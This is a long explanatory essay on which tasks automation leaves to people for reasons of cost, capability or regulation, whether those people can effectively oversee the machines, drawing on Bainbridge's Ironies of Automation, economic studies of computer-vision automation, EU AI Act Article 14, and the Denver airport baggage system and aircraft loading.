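# Where automation stops for cost rather than capability, and whether that keeps humans in oversight roles

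## Which jobs automation leaves to people, and what counts as oversight

Automation rarely moves all of the work in a process from people to machines. Power stations, airports, warehouses and ships run largely by machine but still employ people for particular steps. A residual task is work that people still do after machines have taken over the rest of a process. People may keep a task because no machine can do it, because a law or union contract requires a person, or because a suitable machine would cost more than the wages it saved. The last reason matters for the control of automated systems, including AI. Expensive automation brings some human oversight with it if cost alone keeps people near the machines and those people can catch the machines' mistakes, but both conditions need checking.

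The tasks that automation leaves to people differ greatly in how much control they give. At a large airport, conveyors and scanners carry a suitcase from the check-in desk towards the right flight, and a handler then lifts it into the hold. The handler can set aside a split bag, but has little view of how the sorting system is working and little power to correct it. Operators at an automated plant that Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions in passing in *Ironies of Automation* had more control. Managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual and ran it themselves.

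### How designers divide the work

Engineers call the choice of who does what "function allocation". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) starts from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report contained eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day, which were better at speed, force and repetition but worse at noticing patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Read literally, the list means that a designer should automate whatever a machine does better and leave the rest to people. The report was more cautious than many readings of it. It warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and noted that economics and the need to maintain human skills also affect the choice.

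Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes three traditional strategies for dividing functions between people and machines, following the engineer William Rouse's 1991 classification. Under comparison allocation, the designer gives each function to whichever performs it better, as in the Fitts list. Under leftover allocation, the designer automates everything that technology allows, and people get what remains. Under economic allocation, a person gets the job if automating it would cost more than hiring someone, even where a machine could do it.

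Alphonse Chapanis, one of Fitts's co-authors, made a reasonable case for leftover allocation in 1970. He argued that engineers are right to mechanise whatever they can, because machines do many things faster and more reliably than people and labour is expensive. His argument holds as long as the automated part never needs a person to step in when it fails. Few systems meet that condition, because the designer would have to anticipate every circumstance.

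In practice, leftover and economic allocation overlap, and writers on human factors (the study of how people work with machines) often use "the left-over principle" for both. People are left with chores too rare or trivial to justify the cost of a machine, such as sweeping the floor or assembling a small batch, and with problems too irregular or complex for a designer to specify. The same worker may have both, though they are very different kinds of work.

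Neither strategy starts from the person who will do the job. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, complains that both treat operators "as if they were machine elements", and had earlier pointed out that such operators may not know whether a given function is theirs or the machine's. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, say the approach has prevailed despite much research on its consequences. They object to partial automation of tasks that a person has to think about, where the machine handles part of the task and people do the rest. They see no harm in a car's traction control, which takes over one small sub-task completely.

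De Winter and Dodou report that critics of the Fitts list faulted it for having no place for tasks that people and machines can both do well. Price decides who or what does those tasks. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the whole exercise, on the ground that giving a task to a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an approximation, arguing that machines generally do take over what they do better, and that being cheaper is one way of being better. Both sides can be right, because the list is a fair guide to which jobs disappear but not to what the surviving jobs are like.

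### What happens to the operator

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument about the jobs that automation leaves to people. It draws on other people's studies and deals with process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and would like to remove them altogether. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting whoever does them.

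The operator's main duties are now to watch the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong. Operators take over badly because physical skills fade without practice, and an expert who has spent years watching a control panel may be a novice again. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. A takeover also usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Knowledge of the process fades without use too. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations of operators would not have.

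Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what a process is doing before taking control. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Having operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. And when a computer decides faster than a person can, using more variables, the operator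 cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, because operators no longer learn from ordinary work. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A firm that keeps a person on because the person is cheap has a financial reason to skip both.

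Later writers have mostly found that the argument holds up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added a new one from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures. A software practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies it to the human factors discipline, whose specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, though few of their remedies would work without it.

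None of this applies strongly to baggage handlers, who stay in practice by lifting bags all day and have no display to watch. The decay that Bainbridge described affects people whose job is to wait for a machine to fail.

### Why a step stays human

Some steps are left to people because they are technically difficult to automate. Bainbridge expected people to remain for two other reasons as well. Automating some modes of operation may cost more than the product justifies, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it.

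A step is cost-bound if a machine could do it acceptably but would cost more than a person. For example, engineers could automate the start-up sequence of a plant that starts up twice a year, but the few hours of labour saved would never cover the cost of the work.

A step is capability-bound if no available machine can do it well or safely enough at any reasonable price. Diagnosing a fault that nobody had seen before was such a step in the plants of the early 1980s.

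People still do a rule-bound step because a law, a certification requirement or a labour contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a rule for organisations that use AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Once the relevant part applies, and with some exceptions, they may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, however accurate the system is.

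Employers seldom publish their reasons for leaving a step to people, so an outsider has to infer them. The most useful check is whether anyone has already automated the step. If firms that pay higher wages or handle much larger volumes use a machine for it, the firms without one are probably saving money by using people. If nobody has automated it even where labour is most expensive, the obstacle is more likely to be capability. The check can mislead, because the machine elsewhere may do an easier version of the step, such as handling standard boxes in a purpose-built hall, or the other country may have different rules.

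To check whether a rule is keeping a person in a step, one can look for the rule's text, and then at places where the rule has lapsed or never applied. If employers there removed the person, the rule was keeping the step human elsewhere; otherwise, there was another reason.

When a machine gets cheaper, a step left to people because of cost moves closer to its break-even point, the price at which automating a further share of the task costs the same as paying people to do it. Automating a step that machines can't yet do requires a better machine, and automating one that a rule reserves for people requires a change in the rule.

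Some cases fit more than one category. A machine that works only with three technicians standing by could count as too expensive or as not good enough, though it seems fairest to include the technicians in its cost. Some rules exist because machines were once judged unsafe, and they may stay in force after that judgement has changed. The category a step belongs to can also change as machines improve. Fitts's co-authors attached a warning about future machines to their list of things people did better, and it applies to every step that now seems beyond what machines can do.

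### A test for oversight

The reason for a person's presence does not settle what the person can do. Oversight means being able to see what an automated system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. That requires four things at once:

- Information: the person can see what the system is doing, including when it goes wrong, and can make sense of it.
- Stop authority: the person has the practical power to halt the system without permission or penalty.
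- Skill and time to act: the person knows what to do, and can do it before the harm happens.
- Freedom from pressure to let things pass: no quota, timetable or impatient superior makes silence the easier choice.

By this test the baggage handler may oversee the loading of the hold, and oversees very little of what happens before it.

Much of the test has a counterpart in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while those are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs. Overseers must also be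 able to interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (activeMind.legal).

Article 26(2) also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to a compliance guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. A commentary, *EU AI Act human oversight*, interprets the power to override as one that a person can exercise without escalating the matter. Those words are not in the statute, but needing a manager's approval to stop the system would weaken that power.

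The Act gives less support for the conditions about time and pressure. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't say how long they should have to do it, so Bainbridge is the better source on time. The provision on automation bias covers only the overseer's own tendency to trust the machine. A person can be fully aware of that tendency and still approve its output without checking because a queue is building up. Bainbridge tells the story of the night-shift operators to show how much people value using their skill, but it also shows how easily the pressure of a manager's presence can stop operators from using a manual switch.

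Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

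The same amendment removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 will apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as relocating the protection rather than dropping it. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under the aviation regulation. For driverless trucks, warehouse robots and airliners, Article 14 therefore mainly describes what oversight should involve, and enforceable duties will have to come from the law of each sector.

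### Exceptions and unnoticed errors

Exception handling means dealing with the cases that an automated system hands over to a person, while verification means checking work that the system treats as correct. Suppose a machine sorts a thousand letters by reading the addresses. It diverts twenty that it cannot read to a clerk, but it misreads another five and sends them to the wrong towns without flagging them. The clerk may resolve all twenty correctly and still catch none of the five errors, because the clerk never sees those letters.

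Someone in a job like the clerk's can be busy and skilled and still not see the errors that the machine fails to detect. Finding them requires a separate source of information, such as a sample of sorted letters or a customer complaint. Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm is about verification. Article 14 also implies a need for verification, because overseers must be able to detect unexpected performance, which a system may not flag.

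Verification can also be expensive, since a person may have to make a decision again to check it properly. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is less efficient. Either way, the firm loses part of the savings from automation. It can put off paying for verification, but not for exception handling, because somebody has to deliver the twenty letters.

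## Why a firm may stop short of full automation

The number of letters a sorting machine leaves to a clerk depends partly on price. A machine that could read worse handwriting would leave fewer, but it would cost more. A firm that wants the cheapest operation stops automating at the point where the extra cost of a better machine would exceed the wages it saved.

The firm is adding up two things: what it pays for the machine, and what it pays people for the work the machine doesn't do. Let W be the cost of doing everything by hand, r the share of the work that the firm automates, and K(r) the cost of a machine that can handle that share. Then:

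total cost = K(r) + (1 − r) × W

The firm chooses the r that makes this total smallest. Each extra percentage point of automation saves the same amount in wages. If each extra point costs more than the one before, partial automation may be the cheapest choice.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm handles 1,000,000 cases a year and pays people $1 for each case they do by hand. It can choose from three machines. All the figures are invented and yearly.

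| Share automated | Machine | Wages for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 99% | $300,000 | $10,000 | $310,000 |
| 100% | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |

The firm stops at 90% because the 99% machine would cost $200,000 more and save only $90,000 in wages. Going from 99% to 100% would cost another $1.2 million and save only $10,000. Automation costs about 11 cents per case for the first 900,000 cases, $2.22 for the next 90,000 and $120 for the last 10,000, while a person costs $1 per case. The 100,000 cases that people still handle are therefore cost-bound. The 99% machine would break even with the 90% machine if it cost $190,000 a year.

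How much a firm automates depends on its volume of cases as well as on price. If each machine's cost is fixed however many cases it handles, a firm with 100,000 cases a year would buy nothing, because even the cheapest machine costs as much as the firm's entire wage bill. A firm with 10 million cases would buy the 99% machine, and one with more than 120 million would automate everything. The assumption of a fixed cost is roughly true of software and much less true of robots.

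At the original firm, the people who handle the remaining 100,000 cases never see the 900,000 that the machine completed, some of which may be wrong. Checking all 900,000 at $0.20 each would add $180,000 and bring the total cost to $380,000. The firm leaves the remaining cases to people because choosing the 90% machine over the 99% one saves $110,000. That saving is less than the check would cost, and the firm gets it whether or not anyone checks the machine's work. The firm has a financial reason to check only if it expects doing so to avoid more than $180,000 in losses.

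A firm may even have a reason to design its process with fewer checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row and a person verifies only the last output. For example, AI runs a data analysis and drafts the report, and a data scientist checks the report. Adding another step to the AI's chain doesn't increase the cost of checking, though it makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. Giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint. The cheapest arrangement can therefore give AI a step that a person would do better.

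### Why the last few per cent cost so much

The invented prices were chosen to rise steeply. The most detailed evidence on real prices comes from *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which studies computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Its cost estimates rely on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how an AI model's errors fall as its developers increase its training data, computing power and size. Each further improvement takes a larger increase in those inputs than the last.

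To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned an existing image-recognition model, meaning that they gave it extra training for particular tasks. They tried 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size. The tasks ranged from sorting images into two categories to sorting them into 500, and the models from about 7,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 88 million. The 4,000 resulting observations fitted this formula closely:

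ln H = ln(α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G) + k

H is the model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers. D is the number of training examples, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated, and most of them vary with the number of categories. Each fraction shrinks more and more slowly as its input grows, and increasing one input doesn't change the other two fractions, so a developer who only collects more data soon reduces the loss very little.

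For a two-category task, such as separating defective parts from sound ones, a small training set-up would replace about 80% of the human work and a medium one about 91%. The medium set-up used four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times as large, so the extra 11 percentage points took a hundred times as much training computation. On the 500-category task, the same expansion raised the share from 35% to 75%. Extra spending achieves much more on a hard task that the system has barely begun to handle than on an easy one that is nearly fully automated.

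Some evidence suggests a similar difficulty outside computer vision. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software. They measured whether the agents gave the same result on repeated attempts, coped with reworded instructions or failing tools, and could tell when they were likely to fail. Recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models, and it supports the steep cost curve only indirectly because it measured performance rather than cost. If dependable agents need something other than a more capable model, some of the work left to people may be limited by capability rather than cost, and spending more on the same methods would not automate it.

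### From accuracy to working time

A machine's accuracy doesn't directly tell an employer how much labour it will save. Li and colleagues connect the two with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of a task reflects how many answers are possible and how likely each one is:

H_task = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each answer. With two equally likely answers the entropy is about 0.69, and with 500 it is about 6.2. Whoever does the task has to reduce that uncertainty to the level that competent workers normally reach, H_req, which is above zero because competent workers make mistakes. If the AI alone reduces it to H_AI, the share of labour saved is:

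r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1

A hypothetical task with ten equally likely answers has an entropy of about 2.3. If workers normally reduce that uncertainty to 0.3 and the AI reduces it to 0.8, the AI does 1.5 of the 2.0 units of work, or 75%, and people do the rest. Full automation would require the AI to reach 0.3 by itself.

The link between uncertainty and time comes from psychology experiments by Hick (1952) and Hyman (1953), who found that people's reaction times in a choice task rise in proportion to its entropy. The paper also cites later work on reading and on two-way decisions. These studies mostly involve quick judgements, so they are weak evidence that the same relationship holds for a radiologist studying a difficult scan. The formula also treats people and AI as perfect substitutes and has no separate term for time spent checking the AI's work.

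Computer vision can do only the visual part of a task. A driver inspecting a truck also listens to the engine, for instance. If δ is the visual share, the firm's total cost becomes:

total cost = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

The first term is wages for the visual work that the AI does not do and for all the non-visual work. The second, κ, is the cost of building and running an AI system of the chosen accuracy. The sum is the same as in the invented example, except that it includes wages for non-visual work.

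The invented firm divides the work by case, though, so the machine either finishes a case or leaves it alone. In the researchers' radiology example, the AI may instead narrow down the possible findings on a scan, and the radiologist chooses among those that remain. The radiologist still sees that scan and has some chance of spotting an error.

That arrangement may not be the most efficient. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who conclude that an organisation does best to let AI decide the cases it is confident about and send people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions as well adds little, partly because they make less effort when they see a confident prediction. But if AI decides the confident cases alone, nobody reviews the ones it gets wrong.

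### What a single firm can afford

Several of the same researchers had previously studied when a firm would replace people completely on a visual task, without considering partial automation (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond AI Exposure*). They gave the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks could save at most about $14,000 a year. Their standard estimate for a vision system was $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, not counting data and computing.

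No bakery of that size would buy the system. It becomes worthwhile only at what the paper calls the minimum viable scale, where there is enough work to bring its average cost down to that of a person. Only 23% of the pay that US firms spent on visual tasks that AI might do went to tasks worth automating for an individual firm. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

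The researchers also considered a bare-bones version with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which would cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. That raised the share to 49%. Even under these very favourable assumptions, about half of the work stayed with people, because it is scattered in small amounts across many firms and occupations.

They found that costs have to fall exponentially to produce a steady rise in the share of work worth automating. In their simulations, which began in 2022, half of the visual work was worth automating by 2026 if costs halved every year, but less than half was by 2042 if costs fell 10% a year. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team describe a disruptive first wave of tasks that are already worth automating, followed by a slower one that depends on new business models or much lower costs.

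The researchers had no cost data for systems more than 95% accurate, so they extrapolated for the roughly 40% of tasks that need higher accuracy. Alternative extrapolations did not change the overall result much, but the cost estimates are least certain in the range that matters most here, where a firm decides whether to pay for the last few percentage points of accuracy.

The 2026 paper adds partial automation and the new experiments to this framework. It covers 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from a US Department of Labor database of what each job involves. The researchers surveyed 3,778 people about the accuracy the tasks require. They call the respondents domain experts, although they recruited them through an online survey platform in 2023 and relied on them to say which occupations they knew. Respondents estimated how often workers get a task wrong, and how often someone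 guessing blindfolded would. The AI model GPT-4o then estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers reviewed its answers. By these estimates, inspecting a light truck takes about 20 judgements, each between "working" and "not working", and a zoologist identifying an animal makes one judgement among as many as 500 species.

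By these estimates, about 11% of visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating when each firm builds its own systems. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. People keep the other 89%, and more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing.

The main reason is the fixed cost, estimated at $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, or about $3.5 million over five years. To recover that, a firm would have to spend roughly $770,000 a year on the visual part of one task in one occupation, even without data or computing costs. Few firms employ enough people on the same visual task to spend that much. The $3.5 million figure comes from a single IBM project that forecast time series rather than interpreting images, so the 11% is a rough estimate.

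It is also less than half of the earlier 23%, probably because the later paper assumes higher costs. Its engineering is more expensive, and its systems need retraining six times a year rather than once. On its own, allowing partial automation might be expected to raise the figure, because it gives firms an extra option.

### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the best permanent choice for firms and need not be a stage on the way to full automation. Their results give this only limited support. Most of the automation that individual firms find worthwhile is partial, but by far the most common outcome at that scale is no automation, and the results change completely once firms can share a system.

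Suppose one supplier builds a system and every firm in the same line of business uses it. The fixed cost is then spread over all of them, and the share of visual pay worth automating jumps from 11% to 96.7%. With a single system for each task across the whole US economy it reaches 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation. Partial automation accounts for less than 4 points. Where it survives at the level of an industry group, the AI does 93.4% of the visual work on average, which leaves very little for people. (Computer vision itself remains a small matter economically, since all of this comes to less than 4% of total US pay.)

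The cost curve is as steep as before, but it matters much less to a supplier with enough customers. For the same reason, the invented firm would automate everything if it had more than 120 million cases. The researchers treat the economy-wide figure as an upper limit but describe sharing within an industry as realistic in the near term. They also point out that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models to everyone at a price per use. Shared deployment has already happened for work those models can do without much customisation.

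The best defence of the long-run claim is that sharing systems may be harder than the model assumes. Svanberg and colleagues found that economy-wide systems would make 88% of pay for visual tasks worth automating, but they gave several reasons to doubt such wide sharing. A system that finds broken bones on X-rays may be useless for finding cancer on ultrasound. The firms that hold the necessary data may not want to release it. Suppliers must also sell to many separate businesses, and the researchers cite a sales success rate as low as 20% for business software. The researchers expected falling costs to spread computer vision further than shared platforms would. These objections are reasonable for specialised systems but weaken as general-purpose models need less adaptation to each customer.

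Complexity is another reason some work might stay with people. At the industry-group scale, AI in the model takes over 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, nearly all of it through full automation, because their inspections involve few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on the visual tasks in the study, and AI takes over a little less than half of that, with no task fully automated, because there are many species to tell apart and few zoologists over whom to spread the cost. Partial automation looks more likely to last in jobs like theirs than in general.

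In other theoretical work, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026, *Data-Driven Automation*) derive conditions under which an economy ends up partly or fully automated. Even on the path to full automation in their model, the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks very slowly. People could therefore keep some tasks for a long time, though not permanently.

The tasks left to people could also disappear several at a time. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the others well, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating those too. Comparing a machine with a person one task at a time therefore gives the wrong answer. Automation may be worthwhile only if the firm automates a group of tasks together,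 so a task that looks safe when assessed alone may still be automated with the rest of its group.

### What the calculation leaves out

Li and colleagues count the cost of engineers, data, training and computing but leave out physical equipment, a serious omission for most work in airports, warehouses and mines. A supplier can copy a vision system to a thousand sites at little extra cost, but a firm has to buy, install and repair a robot arm at each site to act on the system's output. We can therefore infer little from the jump from 11% to 97% about tasks that involve lifting or fastening things. A firm may also have to reorganise its work around a new system, and the model doesn't include that cost either.

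The model also leaves out liability. It counts only saved wages as a benefit and requires the AI only to match the accuracy of a competent worker. Two tasks with the same required accuracy count as equally demanding, even if a mistake would ruin a cake in one and crash an aircraft in the other. The researchers leave payoffs that depend on the consequences of errors to future work. Including them could shift the predicted level of automation in either direction. A firm that had to pay for the damage might keep more people to check the machine or buy a machine more accurate than people, but it might do neither if the damage fell on somebody else.

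The model also leaves out rules that limit which steps can be automated. Security screeners rank as the most automatable occupation because software could do their inspections cheaply, regardless of whether a regulator would allow it.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the value of oversight. Someone who handles the remaining cases may notice that the machine has started to go wrong and be able to stop it before it does much harm. The formula includes only that person's wages, so a firm following it would replace them once a machine costs less, however many faults they have caught.

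## Loading aircraft and securing containers by hand

Li and colleagues left physical equipment out of their estimates, but an airport or seaport that automates must buy and maintain a lot of it. In the 1990s, the city of Denver's plan for such equipment went badly wrong.

### Denver's automated baggage system

The farthest concourse at Denver's new airport was about a mile from the terminal, and planners wanted a faster way to move bags than the usual tugs, small tractors that pull trains of carts. *New Denver Airport* (1994), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, describes the system they ordered. Some 4,000 "telecarts" would run on more than 17 miles of track at up to 24 miles an hour, and photocells and radio readers would direct each one. Bags would reach their aircraft within 20 minutes.

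Consultants had advised Denver against an airport-wide automated baggage system. According to the chronology in GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995), one of them told the city in August 1990 that nobody could finish such a system by the planned opening in October 1993, and the city settled for tugs and carts. The city changed its mind in July 1991, after baggage experts from two airlines said there was enough time, and signed the final contract with BAE Automated Systems in May 1992, 17 months before the planned opening.

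In the first large-scale test, in February 1994, a photocell could not detect bags piled up on a conveyor belt, so the system kept unloading more bags onto the pile. After another jam, the system lost track of which telecarts were full and loaded bags into full ones, so that some spilled onto the track. Anyone standing beside the belt would have seen both faults immediately, but the computer had no record of either.

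The airport opened in February 1995, sixteen months late. By then the cost of the baggage system had risen from about $195 million to over $290 million. GAO had estimated that the delay would cost the airport and airlines about $360 million in total, including $86 million for a conventional backup system and changes to the automated one. The city cut the required speed from 65 to 30 bags a minute on each line. Only United Airlines used the system, at first just for outgoing and odd-sized bags. De Neufville (1994), in *The baggage system at Denver*, blamed the system's problems on the difficulty of running a new and complex system close to its capacity, and expected United to make it work by drastically simplifying it.

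Westword's *The DIA Underground*, reported from the baggage tunnel in early 1996, describes a woman whose job was to watch the bags go by overhead. If bags flew off or machinery fell on the track, she could shut the whole system down, an authority many overseers lack. She could also see faults that the sensors missed, but she spent the day reading paperbacks, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account of vigilance. Baggage handlers nearby did crosswords until the system failed and they had to drive the bags themselves. Over Christmas, United had gone back to tugs and carts to move 55,000 bags a day, so it was paying for both the automated system and the workers who filled in for it.

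In June 2005, AP's *United Will Abandon Troubled Baggage System in Denver* (2005) reported that United would stop using the airport's automated baggage system. In August, The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) put the saving in maintenance at $1 million a month. GAO's accounts show total maintenance of $1.83 million for the first half of 1994, before the airport opened. The city owned the system, and United's lease required the airline to pay the city $60 million a year until 2025. Unless it could renegotiate, United would have to keep paying for equipment it no longer used. It abandoned the system anyway because using people cost less than running the machinery, even though the machinery was already built.

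Cost was only part of the reason, though. A United spokesman quoted in Computerwoche's *United axes troubled baggage system at Denver airport* said that the expense of misdirected and damaged bags mattered more than the maintenance bill, and a United manager said that handlers made fewer errors than the computer, so the limit was partly one of capability. The problem was this design rather than baggage automation in general, since United was choosing high-speed conveyor belts for its projects in Washington and San Francisco. The return to manual work did not create jobs overall. United needed more handlers but fewer maintenance workers, so by 2005 the system was hardly saving labour.

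### Loading bags into the hold

BAE also tried to automate the last step with a telescoping conveyor that would carry bags from the track to the aircraft's door, but that failed too. Handlers still load bags one at a time into most narrow-body aircraft, the single-aisle planes that fly most short routes. On wide-body aircraft, handlers usually pack the bags into containers and then roll the containers aboard, according to the National Academies. *Exploratory Study in Container Loading Embraer 190 Aircraft* (AuYeung, 2014) describes how one handler works inside the cramped hold of a narrow-body aircraft, stacking bags and deciding where each should go.

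Airbus' *A320 Family cargo Containers/pallets movement*, written after an incident in 2013, says that about a third of the narrow-body A320 family had an optional system that moves containers along the hold on powered rollers, mainly to save labour and time. Since some airlines use it, those that don't are probably making a choice about cost. Airline Routes & Ground Services' *Containers can take the strain* reports that US operators of the A320 still load by hand, as do many operators of the Boeing 737, and mentions the weight of the containers and the roller floor beneath them. An airline burns fuel to carry that weight on every flight, but it needs loaders only when the aircraft is on the ground. AuYeung notes that aircraft makers also resist extra weight because it reduces the load a plane can carry or the distance it can fly.

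Containers may not save time either. In a 2009 conference paper, *Improvements to Ground Handling Operations and Their Benefits to Direct Operating Costs*, Gomez and Scholz compared several loading methods for an A320 on a 500-nautical-mile flight. They concluded that loading containers is slower than loading loose bags with modern aids, so containers make sense mainly where labour is expensive. These aids include a belt loader that extends into the hold and brings each bag to the person stacking it, and a sliding carpet, a moving floor that carries bags to the far end of the hold so only one worker has to be inside.

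| Method | Turnaround time saved | Handling cost per flight | Cost per seat-mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding carpet | 10.5 minutes | $48 less | 1.37% less |
| Extending belt loader | 10.5 minutes | no change | 1.13% less |
| Containers, loading and unloading at once | 21 minutes | $279 more | 0.51% less |

The container figures assume that crews can load at one door while unloading at another, which would require an aircraft with a single connected hold. The figures for the extending belt loader and the sliding carpet rely on manufacturers' claims that they halve loading time. All three sets of figures also assume that bags take longer to load than passengers take to board. If boarding takes longer, faster loading doesn't let the plane leave any sooner. In that case, the model shows no saving for the airline from the belt loader and a saving of $48 a flight from the carpet, not counting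 its purchase price, which the researchers didn't have.

The model also leaves out most of the cost of injuries. AuYeung cites research by Geoff Dell estimating that baggage handlers' back injuries cost 16 airlines between $17.6 million and $23.7 million a year from 1992 to 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in *Manual handling risks during baggage handling on the ramp* that extending belt loaders and sliding floors do the most to reduce the risk from loose bags. But the airline chooses the aircraft, the airport runs the site, a manufacturer designs the loader and often a separate handling company employs the people. HSE's *Musculoskeletal ill-health risks for airport baggage handlers* found that little thought had gone into how these parts fit together, which often leaves the handlers no chance to reduce the risk. A handling company that bought better loaders would pay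 for faster turnarounds that mostly benefit the airline. So a step can stay manual even where automating more of it would be cheaper overall.

### Trials of loading robots

Interest in automating the work has grown as handlers have become harder to hire. Japan Airlines was due to begin a trial of about three years with two Chinese-made humanoid robots at Tokyo's Haneda airport in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAL to Test Humanoid Robots for Airport Ground Handling Work* (2026). The robots' tasks include moving containers and working the levers that secure them, but they are to operate autonomously only later. According to Airways (2026), the president of the airline's partner in the trial said that airports look highly automated but still rely heavily on people behind the scenes.

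A joint baggage programme whose members include Narita, Incheon, Brussels and Heathrow airports has also taken up automated loading, according to Falconer (2026) in *NRT, ICN, BRU, LHR and nlmtd discuss expansion of BOOST baggage innovation*. In October, Mehra (2026), an analyst at Lufthansa's innovation unit, wrote in *Robotik hebt ab* that airlines and airports hardly invest in robotics, though he listed 25 companies that could change ground handling.

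Containers have standard shapes and fixed levers, so they are an easier start for a robot than a heap of soft bags, pushchairs and skis in a low hold. The choice between loose bags and containers depends largely on cost. Robots don't yet seem capable of replacing the person who stacks the loose bags, and the Haneda trial will provide little evidence about this unless its robots move on to that work.

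### What a baggage loader can check

Loaders can see the condition of the bags, how full the hold is and whether a net or latch is in place. They can stop the belt loader, and they stay in practice. They can also catch some earlier errors by scanning a bag's label to check whether the bag belongs on the flight. The scan compares the label with the airline's records, so it cannot reveal a mistake in those records.

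Weight is harder to judge. An aircraft's balance depends on how its load is spread, and loaders follow an instruction that sets out what goes in each hold. The aviation-safety article *Loading of Aircraft with Cargo* says that for loose bags, the weight calculation uses the number of bags and an assumed average weight. A loader may notice that one bag is unusually heavy, but can't easily tell that a whole load is heavier than assumed. Staff weigh containers before loading them, so the airline has better weight information for containers than for loose bags loaded by hand.

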